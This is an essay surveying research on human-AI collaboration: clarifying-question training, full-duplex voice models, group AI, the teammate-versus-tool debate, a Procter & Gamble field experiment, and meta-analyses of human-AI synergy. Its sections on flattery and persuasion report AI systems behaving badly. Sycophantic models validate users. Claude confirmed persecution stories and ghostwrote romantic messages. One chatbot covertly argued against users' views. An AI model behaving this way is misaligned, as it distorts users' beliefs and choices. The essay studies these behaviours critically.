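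A model that learns to ask questions can also ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions it had not been trained on, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, against 15 per cent for GPT-4o, but answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, against 96 per cent for GPT-4o. If asking an unnecessary question and failing to ask a necessary one count as equally bad, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often than GPT-4o only when more than 38 per cent of users' questions are ambiguous. Failing to ask will often do more harm than asking needlessly, as it did with the flour, and that lowers the threshold. For quick factual queries, answering directly may still be better.

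For the human study, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three models, chosen at random, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People also spent 15.6 per cent less time with CollabLLM than with the version told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. About 57 per cent rated their CollabLLM document as very good, compared with 39 per cent for the original model.

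One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", whereas some CollabLLM users complained that it asked them to repeat what they had already told it.

These are useful results for so small a model, but the participants graded their own documents, and no independent reader checked whether the writing was better. Because everyone had to keep talking for eight turns, the study also could not measure how many people would have preferred to stop after the first draft.

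Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, point out that language models playing users are too cooperative and too much alike, while real users can be unclear, impatient or unwilling to share information. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained a model specifically to imitate users and had it work through coding and maths problems with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6 per cent with a conventional simulated user to 57.4 per cent with the more realistic one. A model that trains with cooperative simulated users may learn to ask questions that real people ignore or cannot answer.

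CollabLLM's simulated users also have a goal from the start. In the writing task, the target article already exists, and the model earns its reward by helping the user reproduce it. The baker who discovers while reading a draft that she cares about extractor fans has no such target. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", so some of the learned behaviour seems to carry over to people who are still working out what they want, although the model is not rewarded for helping them do so.

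### Listening while talking

CollabLLM still waits for the user to finish a message before it responds. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) presents a system that doesn't have to wait. The company, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, thinks turn-taking wastes much of what a person could contribute. An ordinary model takes in nothing until the user's turn ends, and nothing new while it replies unless someone interrupts it. The company compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email instead of in person.

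Most voice assistants hide the problem with a separate program that listens for a pause and guesses that the speaker has finished. This program is much less intelligent than the model, and a person can trigger it just by pausing to think. It also uses only sound, so if someone asks the assistant to count push-ups through the camera, the assistant may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent because it hears no further speech.

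Thinking Machines Lab divides time into what it calls micro-turns. About five times a second, the model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech or silence. Since new input keeps arriving while the model talks, it can stop mid-sentence if a user shakes her head. It can also translate while someone is speaking, or interrupt when it detects a mistake. Because the model's record includes silence and overlapping speech, and the company trained it from scratch on this format, it needs no separate program to determine whose turn it is.

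Two hundred milliseconds is too short for difficult reasoning, so a second model works in the background, searching the web, using tools or thinking through a problem. The fast model sends it the whole conversation rather than a single query, and keeps talking to the user while it works. As results come back, the fast model brings them into the conversation when they suit what the user is doing. If the baker asks whether her lease lets her install a second oven, the fast model can ask about the oven's power supply while the background model reads the lease.

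The company compared its first model, TML-Interaction-Small, with voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The model did best on timing and handling interruptions, but rivals scored higher on several other tests.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (lower is better) | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 seconds (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking) |
| Handling interruptions and background speech (FD-bench 1.5) | 77.8 | 54.3 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking) |
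| Completing spoken tasks with tools (FD-bench 3) | 68%, with the background model | 58% (GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest thinking) |
| Following instructions through a spoken conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4 | 48.5 (GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest thinking) |
| Answering questions about live video (QIVD) | 54% | 59% (Qwen 3.5 Omni) |
| Reasoning about spoken problems (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with the background model | 96.6% (GPT-Realtime-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking) |
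| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 89.7% | 95.2% (GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest thinking) |

The rivals' scores show the trade-off between speed and reasoning that the two-model design is meant to avoid. GPT-Realtime-2.0 takes 1.18 seconds to reply with minimal thinking and 1.63 seconds at its highest setting. With the background model, Thinking Machines Lab's system nearly matches the best reasoning score and starts talking after only 0.40 seconds, though the user may still have to wait for the answer.

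The company also tested whether models could speak at a set time, correct someone in mid-sentence, count repeated exercises on video, or say when an action started and stopped. It reports that no existing model could do these things in any meaningful way. The company chose or adapted the tests to show what its own design makes possible, so its large lead is unsurprising. More seriously, none of the tests measures collaboration. FD-bench 1.5, for instance, plays recorded audio to the model, so the model isn't working with a person on a task. Having people draft leases or repair ovens with each type of system would test the company's central claim more directly.

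Clark and Brennan's work, which Thinking Machines Lab cites, gives some reason to expect mixed results from such an experiment. They listed eight properties of a medium that make grounding easier. The company mentions three of them, namely sharing the same surroundings, receiving messages as the other person produces them, and being able to send and receive at once. Two of the others are being able to reread a message and to revise one before sending it, which letters and email allow but spoken conversation does not. So live speech should suit a job where the person is pointing at a faulty oven. A lawyer who needs to compare clause 4 with clause 31 of a forty-page lease may be better off with text, even if she talks to the system while she reads.

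The design has other limits, most of which the company acknowledges. Continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's working memory, making very long sessions difficult. The system also works much worse over a poor internet connection. The model has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, and the company's larger models were too slow for live conversation. In May 2026 the company planned a limited preview within months, followed by a wider release and larger models later in the year.

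It soon had competition from OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had introduced GPT-Live, a family of "full-duplex" audio models, which can listen and speak at the same time. Meta said users could interrupt its Muse Spark model or switch languages mid-conversation. Part of the appeal is comfort, since a one-second pause feels awkward in speech but not in a text chat. How closely such models should imitate a person is a separate design question.

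### Seeing the work and changing its course

A fast conversation is of limited use if people can't see the AI's work. Unger and Narayanan's proposed technical agenda for collaborative agents starts with "white-box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, along with their notes and partial drafts. In the flour example, a white-box agent would have displayed "assumed: Friday the 5th" next to the order. In a lease, it might show that the deposit terms came from an office template and may not apply to shops.

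Unger and Narayanan note that people may not understand an agent's steps even when they can see them, because the agent may approach the task so differently from a human. They therefore want developers to train agents on the intermediate steps too, using the records of professional work that companies now collect. This could make an agent slower or less accurate if the most effective method is one no lawyer would recognise. Reading the steps also takes time. At 250 words a minute, the lawyer would need 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word account of how the agent wrote the lease, so the agent needs to pick out the few assumptions she is likely to dispute.

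Unger and Narayanan also want AI to respond quickly enough for conversation. Two colleagues could not hold a conversation if one left the room for 20 minutes after every question. They say users must now choose between chatbots that answer quickly but superficially and agents that work thoroughly but interrupt the exchange. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the documentation of a recent leading model, according to which some people who worked with the model hands-on found it too slow and got less value from it, while long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability.

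An agent's speed depends on much more than its model. Each search, web page and program it uses adds delay, so Unger and Narayanan suggest redesigning these tools as well. They hope that quick feedback would restore the absorption, or "flow", that programmers miss when they supervise agents. This is a hypothesis, and the habits of heavy users suggest otherwise. Someone who runs 50 agents at once, like the OpenAI developer Peter Steinberger, gains little from any one of them answering in half a second. Low latency matters most to people who want to stay with one piece of work, and there may be fewer of them as agents become better at working alone.

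The two-model design could reduce this conflict, since a fast model can discuss a job with the user while a slower one carries it out. But the fast model can only discuss what the slower one has passed on. If the slower model doesn't pass on its assumptions, the user gets quick, pleasant replies about work that neither the user nor the fast model can inspect.

Steering is the part of the agenda that depends most on the others. Unger and Narayanan want people to guide an agent continually while it works, and they say mainstream coding agents have only a primitive version of this. Suppose an agent is halfway through drafting a baker's ten-year lease when she learns that the landlord will agree to only five years. The agent has to work out which parts of its draft depend on the ten-year term. The break clauses and rent reviews need to change, but the fire clause does not. Starting again would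 waste good work, and changing only the term on the first page could leave a rent review in year seven of a five-year lease. Recording its assumptions would make this much easier for the agent and for the baker, who could see what to correct before the agent built on it.

Steering adds little when a new draft takes only two minutes, as with the lease. It is useful when a job takes hours or uses expensive resources.

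### Working with a whole group

All these systems mainly serve one person at a time, but the baker's lease also involves a landlord, a lawyer and perhaps a business partner. The San Francisco start-up humans& set out to build AI for groups. Its founders include Andi Peng, formerly of Anthropic, and Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, both formerly of xAI. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*, a sceptical report from early 2026, quotes Peng's objection to training models to work alone for 8, 24 or 50 hours. Peng told the *New York Times*, "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

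Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Google Ventures and others invested $480 million, valuing the company at $4.48 billion. It was three months old and had about 20 employees, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Un start-up de inteligență artificială*. The other founders are Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee, and the Stanford professor Noah Goodman. Goodman had already co-authored STaR-GATE, a 2024 method for teaching language models to ask clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues criticise such methods for focusing on questions and neglecting the rest of collaboration.

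The founders described their planned product as something like an instant-messaging app with built-in AI. It would help people work with one another, search the web and do other tasks suited to machines. According to Liberal.gr's *Humans&*, a Greek article that draws on an interview with TechCrunch, the model behind it would ask useful questions, remember what people had said over long periods, and understand their motives and relationships. In a meeting, it might lay out each person's position and point out where they already agreed. The company planned to train it with reinforcement learning over long stretches of time and in settings with several agents, so that it would learn to make and revise plans and keep track of decisions. By late 2026, humans& had released a model called Ampersand and an assistant called Boba.

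The plan to reward long-term results resembles CollabLLM's, but a group makes the reward much harder to define. CollabLLM's formula has one user and one goal, *g*. If the baker wants a short lease, her partner wants the cheapest one and the landlord wants ten years, there is no single *g* for scoring the conversation. Averaging their satisfaction would favour a compromise even when one of them is right about the law. Rewarding agreement would encourage the model to pressure whoever gives in most easily. A model that understands people's motives and relationships could do this effectively, so the choice of reward matters more here than for a system that helps one person write a blog post.

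## Should an AI act like a teammate or like a tool?

A model that understands people's motives and relationships, as humans& intends, has some of the abilities of a good colleague. Designers who agree that AI should serve its users disagree about whether it should also behave like a colleague.

In *The SURE Framework*, Hernandez, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) want AI to act like a teammate. They argue that language-model agents fall short of being genuine collaborators more because they lack social intelligence than because they lack reasoning ability. In their framework, an agent senses the user's mental and emotional state, infers what the user believes and intends, remembers preferences and past reactions, and adjusts its timing and tone accordingly. Such an agent might notice that the baker's replies have become curt, recall that she is at the ovens until ten, and save its question about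 the deposit for later.

Ben Shneiderman, who proposed the two-axis framework, leads the other side. His 2022 book proposes four design metaphors to replace the human-like ones. Designers would build "supertools" instead of intelligent agents, "tele-bots" that a person operates from a distance instead of robot teammates, control centres instead of machines that run themselves, and "active appliances" instead of social robots. He points to smart thermostats and robot vacuums, which sell well without resembling people. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo was popular at trade shows but, according to Taylor's review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, robots of its kind often struggle with basic practical tasks. A supertool for leases might list the clauses, mark the unusual ones in red and log every change, without imitating a person.

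Shneiderman's concerns are responsibility and trust. Suppose the lawyer's software calls itself Alex and writes, "I've checked the fire clause." The baker may think somebody has checked it, and the lawyer may feel that Alex shares the blame if it is wrong, but nobody can sue Alex. Shneiderman wants audit trails, like aircraft flight recorders, so that investigators can trace a failure to the people responsible. Trust is a concern because people who write fluently about property law have usually studied it, so readers may believe software that writes just as fluently about a statute that does not exist.

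Taylor disagrees with Shneiderman's view of computers as only tools. She points out that the Da Vinci surgical robot can work through smaller incisions than a surgeon's hands can. This is a good reason to give some machines a body. But a surgeon still operates the Da Vinci, so it fits Shneiderman's description of a tele-bot.

The better argument for an AI teammate is that it can hold a conversation. A calendar on the screen would have prevented the baker's flour mistake without any conversation, but no designer can provide a display for every detail that might matter in a lease. A system that can ask unexpected questions can cover far more of those details.

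The word "teammate" combines several features that designers can choose separately. A system may converse, take the initiative, build a model of its user, or present itself as a person. Horvitz's email assistant took the initiative in 1999, whether or not its animated character was shown. So evidence that AI can help people as a colleague would does not necessarily show that it should resemble one.

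### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

The main evidence for the teammate side comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (*Organization Science*, 2026), which reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing a proposal for a real problem in baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chat tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, working together remotely. Expert evaluators, who did not know how each proposal had been produced, scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

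The table gives quality and emotions in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Share of proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Change in positive emotions over the task | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
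| Change in negative emotions over the task | 0 | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI produced the most outstanding proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI, both in average quality and in the top tenth, could be due to chance.

The AI also gave people some of the expertise they would otherwise have got from a colleague. When people worked alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI this difference disappeared, and the quality of a proposal did not depend on how technical it was. Employees who seldom worked on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI. They gained almost nothing from working in pairs without AI, although that estimate is imprecise.

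People using AI were worse at choosing which idea to develop. Everyone listed five ideas and chose one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people using AI. The researchers suggest that the AI may have validated weak ideas, or that people had not fully absorbed ideas they had not produced themselves, but they did not test either explanation. Users of AI were also 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, which is hard to reconcile with flattery having made them overconfident. Their final proposals were still better on average because they had better ideas to choose from.

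These results support giving people AI, but they don't show that the AI had to act like a teammate. Everyone in the AI groups used the same kind of chat tool, and nobody used an equally knowledgeable system with a plainer or more human manner. A well-organised database of packaging chemistry might also have helped a marketer write a more technical proposal.

The researchers estimate that about 60 per cent of the gain for people working alone came from the AI taking over functions of a human teammate. They base this on the difference between the AI's benefit to individuals, 0.37 standard deviations, and its benefit to pairs, about 0.15. However, any source of missing knowledge, including a database, would help a lone marketer more than a marketer sitting with a chemist. The researchers call the estimate indicative.

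The emotional results may also reflect employees' reasons for enrolling. They had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who worked without it may have enjoyed the day less. The experiment lasted one day and mostly paired people who did not know each other, so it is weak evidence about colleagues who have worked together for years. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it provides evidence of augmentation but cannot test synergy. Procter & Gamble had given money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company, though they say they kept full independence.

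### Flattery and fluency

Human-like systems can do harm in at least two ways that people often confuse. Fluent conversation can make a system seem more competent than it is, and training a system to win approval can make it sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering its user at the expense of accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than people judging the same situations did. Users still preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. Both kinds of model conversed fluently, so fluency alone cannot explain the extra trust.

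Suppose the baker complains to an AI that her business partner is overcharging the bakery for flour. The AI could reply that she is right to feel exploited, or it could point out that his invoices include delivery. If users tend to give the first kind of reply a thumbs-up, and the developer trains the model on those ratings, the model will learn to take the user's side. This can happen even if the AI has no name or friendly voice. A plain contract checker would learn to approve bad clauses if its developer trained it on clicks from lawyers who liked having their clauses approved.

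Fluency can mislead people even without flattery. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that users take ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. But they report that users treat the mere presence of citations the same way. A plain, impersonal tool that provides many citations can therefore invite misplaced trust too.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how such problems appear in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and the team used software to classify the conversations without reading them. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development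 in a forest might wrongly come to believe that the land is only scrub, yield to pressure to rank jobs above wildlife, or send an AI-written comment that misstates their view.

The researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. On a service with a million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 500 a day.

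In some conversations, Claude answered stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", or definitively labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and told them to wait three or four hours before sending the next one. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues also used artificial prompts to test a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. These results support the concern about training for approval. They could also mean that many people like to defer to someone else,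 which the researchers do not regard as harmful in itself. The share of worrying conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

Human likeness probably matters more for some of these patterns than for others. A tool with no personality could write someone's romantic messages, and confirming a persecution story looks like sycophancy rather than an effect of human likeness. But some users called Claude "Master", "daddy" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Many people seem unlikely to treat a control panel this way. These cases fit Shneiderman's concern best, although observational data cannot show that a plainer interface would have prevented them.

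### Why chatbots persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots do not persuade people mainly by seeming human, because they tended to do better when they behaved less like a person. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

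| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the unrestricted one, so longer conversations do not explain the difference between the two versions. The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective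 as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so the effect is not limited to survey answers.

Facts also mattered in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. An AI told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments had much less effect than the standard version. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments, but had no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the standard version. Shorter replies worked about as well, but they still contained nearly 18 factual claims per conversation.

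Labelling messages as AI-written makes little difference to how persuasive they are. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who the author was. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average in all three groups, even though more than 90 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the views came from AI.

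*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites some evidence for the opposite view, from research in which human-like cues made people more compliant by giving them a sense of another person's presence. Both findings can be right, because testing a label on a paragraph is different from testing a warm voice or a face.

Whether persuading people with facts is harmful depends partly on whether the facts are true. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound but hard to apply in a live chat. Someone who receives 294 words of claims in a second could inspect them but will probably check few. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which most of the chatbots' fact-checked claims were accurate,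 but bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a version of the concern that a month of friendly use of a chatbot makes people easier to persuade than a single conversation with a stranger does. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same before having one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

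This finding is reassuring about politics, since chatbots cannot make people sit through an argument they did not ask for. It is weaker evidence about trust in general. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. The baker is much more likely to bring up a quarrel with her partner, and Sharma and colleagues found the greatest potential for harm in such personal conversations.

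### Understanding people without imitating them

A middle position would keep the understanding that the teammate side wants and drop the human-like presentation that Shneiderman objects to. A lease assistant built this way would remember that the baker worries about the extractor fan, and would ask whether she wants to stay on good terms with the landlord. It would have no human name or face, would not claim feelings or experience, and would show its assumptions in a panel where she could correct them. It could still use speech when she was baking and couldn't type.

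The evidence gives this position some support, because much of what helped people in these experiments was information, which an AI can provide without a human persona. But none of the experiments described here varied how well a system understood its user separately from how human it seemed. The Procter & Gamble experiment varied neither. The labelling experiment changed who people thought had written a message, but the messages did not respond to the reader. *Just the Facts* changed what the AI argued but kept the conversational format the same.

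A direct test could use four versions of the lease assistant. Two would ask about the client's needs and remember the answers, and two would not. Within each pair, one would be a plain panel and the other a named character with a voice. Researchers could plant ten bad clauses in a lease, count how many the lawyers caught, rate the finished lease, and record whom the lawyers blamed for the mistakes that remained. All four versions would need the same training, or the researchers might mistake the effects of a more agreeable model for the effects of a more human one.

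The middle position would gain support if understanding improved the leases in both formats but the character made lawyers miss more bad clauses. The teammate side would have a strong reply if people told the character important things that they did not bother to type into the panel. Measuring blame would also test Shneiderman's claim about responsibility, which the experiments on quality, trust and persuasion barely address.

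One objection is that a system may seem human because it understands the user. The baker might feel more strongly that someone is there when a plain panel asks, "Is this about the rent, or about your partner?" than when a cartoon face recites the opening hours. If so, designers can reduce human likeness but cannot remove it without making the system less useful.

Another concern is that a detailed model of a person could help a system manipulate them. This risk seems smaller than people often assume, at least in politics. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to individuals nor letting them talk with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. But knowing that the baker is lonely and quarrelling with her partner may be more useful to a manipulative system than knowing how she votes.

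Changing how an assistant is presented also doesn't change how it was trained. CollabLLM is trained to find out what its user wants, but part of its reward is a rating of how engaging the conversation was. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference data record what people like in the short term. A developer could instead ask the baker a month later whether she was glad she had sent the message to her partner, though this would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up clicks. If the developer only removes the assistant's name and face, it may still tell her that her partner is exploiting her.

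## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

Testing for synergy requires a measure of the AI working alone, which the Procter & Gamble experiment lacked. Other experiments have measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their results conflict, so researchers have tried to average them.

### Putting experiments on one scale

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The results may be counts of correctly labelled X-rays in one experiment and story ratings out of ten in another, so researchers first convert them all to a common unit. They often use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

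Suppose lawyers working alone judge an average of 70 clauses out of 100 correctly, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of them score between 60 and 80. If lawyers with AI average 75 with the same spread, g is the difference of 5 divided by the standard deviation of 10, or 0.5. The average lawyer with AI then does better than about 69 per cent of lawyers without it. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But g also depends on how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation were 5, the same improvement of five clauses would give a g of 1, with no extra benefit to the client.

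The next step is to average the results, giving more weight to more precise experiments. Suppose one experiment has a g of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and a smaller one has a g of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. If both measure the same true effect, the first gets four times the weight, and the average is 0.32. But diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake reviews probably don't have the same true effect. A random-effects model allows for this by estimating how much the true effects vary and making the weights more equal. If they vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average rises to 0.46.

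### What the earlier experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions.

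In the experiments, human-AI pairs did much better on average than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. They did not show synergy, because on average they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

Pairs also scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62. A pair can beat both the average person and the average AI and still lose to the better of the two on each task. Suppose a lawyer scores 60 and an AI 80 on one task, the lawyer scores 80 and the AI 60 on another, and the pair scores 75 on both. The lawyer and the AI each average 70, so the pair beats both averages, but on each task it scores five points below the better of the two.

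| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against person alone (g) | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks (choosing an option or giving a number) | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work such as writing) | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

(Where the person is stronger, both columns compare the pair with the person. They differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those experiments on their own, both figures came to 0.39.)

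The overall average was negative (−0.23) because of the experiments in which the AI was stronger than the person, which supplied two-thirds of the effect sizes. If two-thirds had instead come from experiments in which the person was stronger, the average would have been roughly +0.13. The overall result therefore partly reflects which tasks and systems researchers chose.

The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, however, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

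The advantage of creation tasks may also be partly due to the person being stronger than the AI. Pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks but by only 0.22 in decision tasks, which suggests that AI was often the weaker party at creative work in those years.

### Fake reviews and photographs of birds

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), one of the 74 papers, contains both a clear loss and a clear win. Paid crowdworkers each labelled 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds, either alone, with an AI's answers, or with the AI's answers and warnings about where it tended to fail. Each group had about 25 people.

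The researchers prepared the answers in advance instead of using a working AI, so that everyone saw the same number of mistakes. There was 1 mistake among the 20 ordinary items and 7 among the 10 items of two difficult kinds. The supposed AI was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73 per cent, but the researchers told participants it was 90 per cent accurate.

In the hotel task, participants had to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from ones that paid writers had invented. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, still four points below the AI alone.

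A participant who knew nothing about reviews could have beaten both by using the warnings to decide when to reverse the AI's answer. The AI was right on only 40 per cent of the reviews with fewer than 50 words and 20 per cent of those with more than three exclamation marks, and the warnings gave accuracy figures of this kind. With only two possible answers, reversing the AI's answer on those ten reviews would have given 7 correct labels, and accepting it on the other 20 would have given 19, for a total of 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent. But the warnings did not make people detectably more accurate on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants may not have known whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong.

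Collaboration worked better in the bird task, where people alone identified 81 per cent of the birds, the AI alone 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. The AI tended to confuse two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. Participants who saw its answers without a warning did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI. Those who saw the warning did not, and they were the only group to do significantly better overall than people working alone.

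Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. The bird and review results fit this, but greater skill does not guarantee a gain. People alone got about 90 per cent of the satellite images right, and adding the AI made no significant difference.

### The results for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI. Its meta-analysis updates itself, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had examined 15,495 records and included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

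| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| 95 per cent interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

If the lawyers' standard deviation is again 10 clauses, AI raises their average score by about five clauses, but lawyer and AI together score three or four clauses below the better of the two alone. The intervals for the two meta-analyses overlap, so these figures do not show that pairs have got worse. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments from the newer comparison, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

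The repeated finding is informative because the systems and papers are so different. But the two analyses are not fully independent, because the same three researchers designed both and used the same statistical model.

Relative skill again mattered, as AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were. AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well in creation tasks.

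### Dividing the work and explaining the answers

In AutoAnalysis, experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of a job showed more augmentation and more synergy. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance.

In one study, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI was using to assess a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. The therapists alone were 75 per cent accurate, the AI alone 87 per cent and the combination 93 per cent. In another, an AI divided images between itself and a person by estimating which of them was more likely to classify each one correctly. Together they reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries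 people wrote from scratch.

Dividing the work may not have caused the better results in AutoAnalysis. Researchers are more likely to divide a job that splits easily into parts suited to people and parts suited to machines, and such a job might favour collaboration however they organised it. Testing this would require randomly assigning human-AI pairs either to divide the work or to do all of it jointly, while keeping the task, people and AI the same.

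The statistical evidence for synergy from division of labour is also fairly weak (p = 0.031). AutoAnalysis tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

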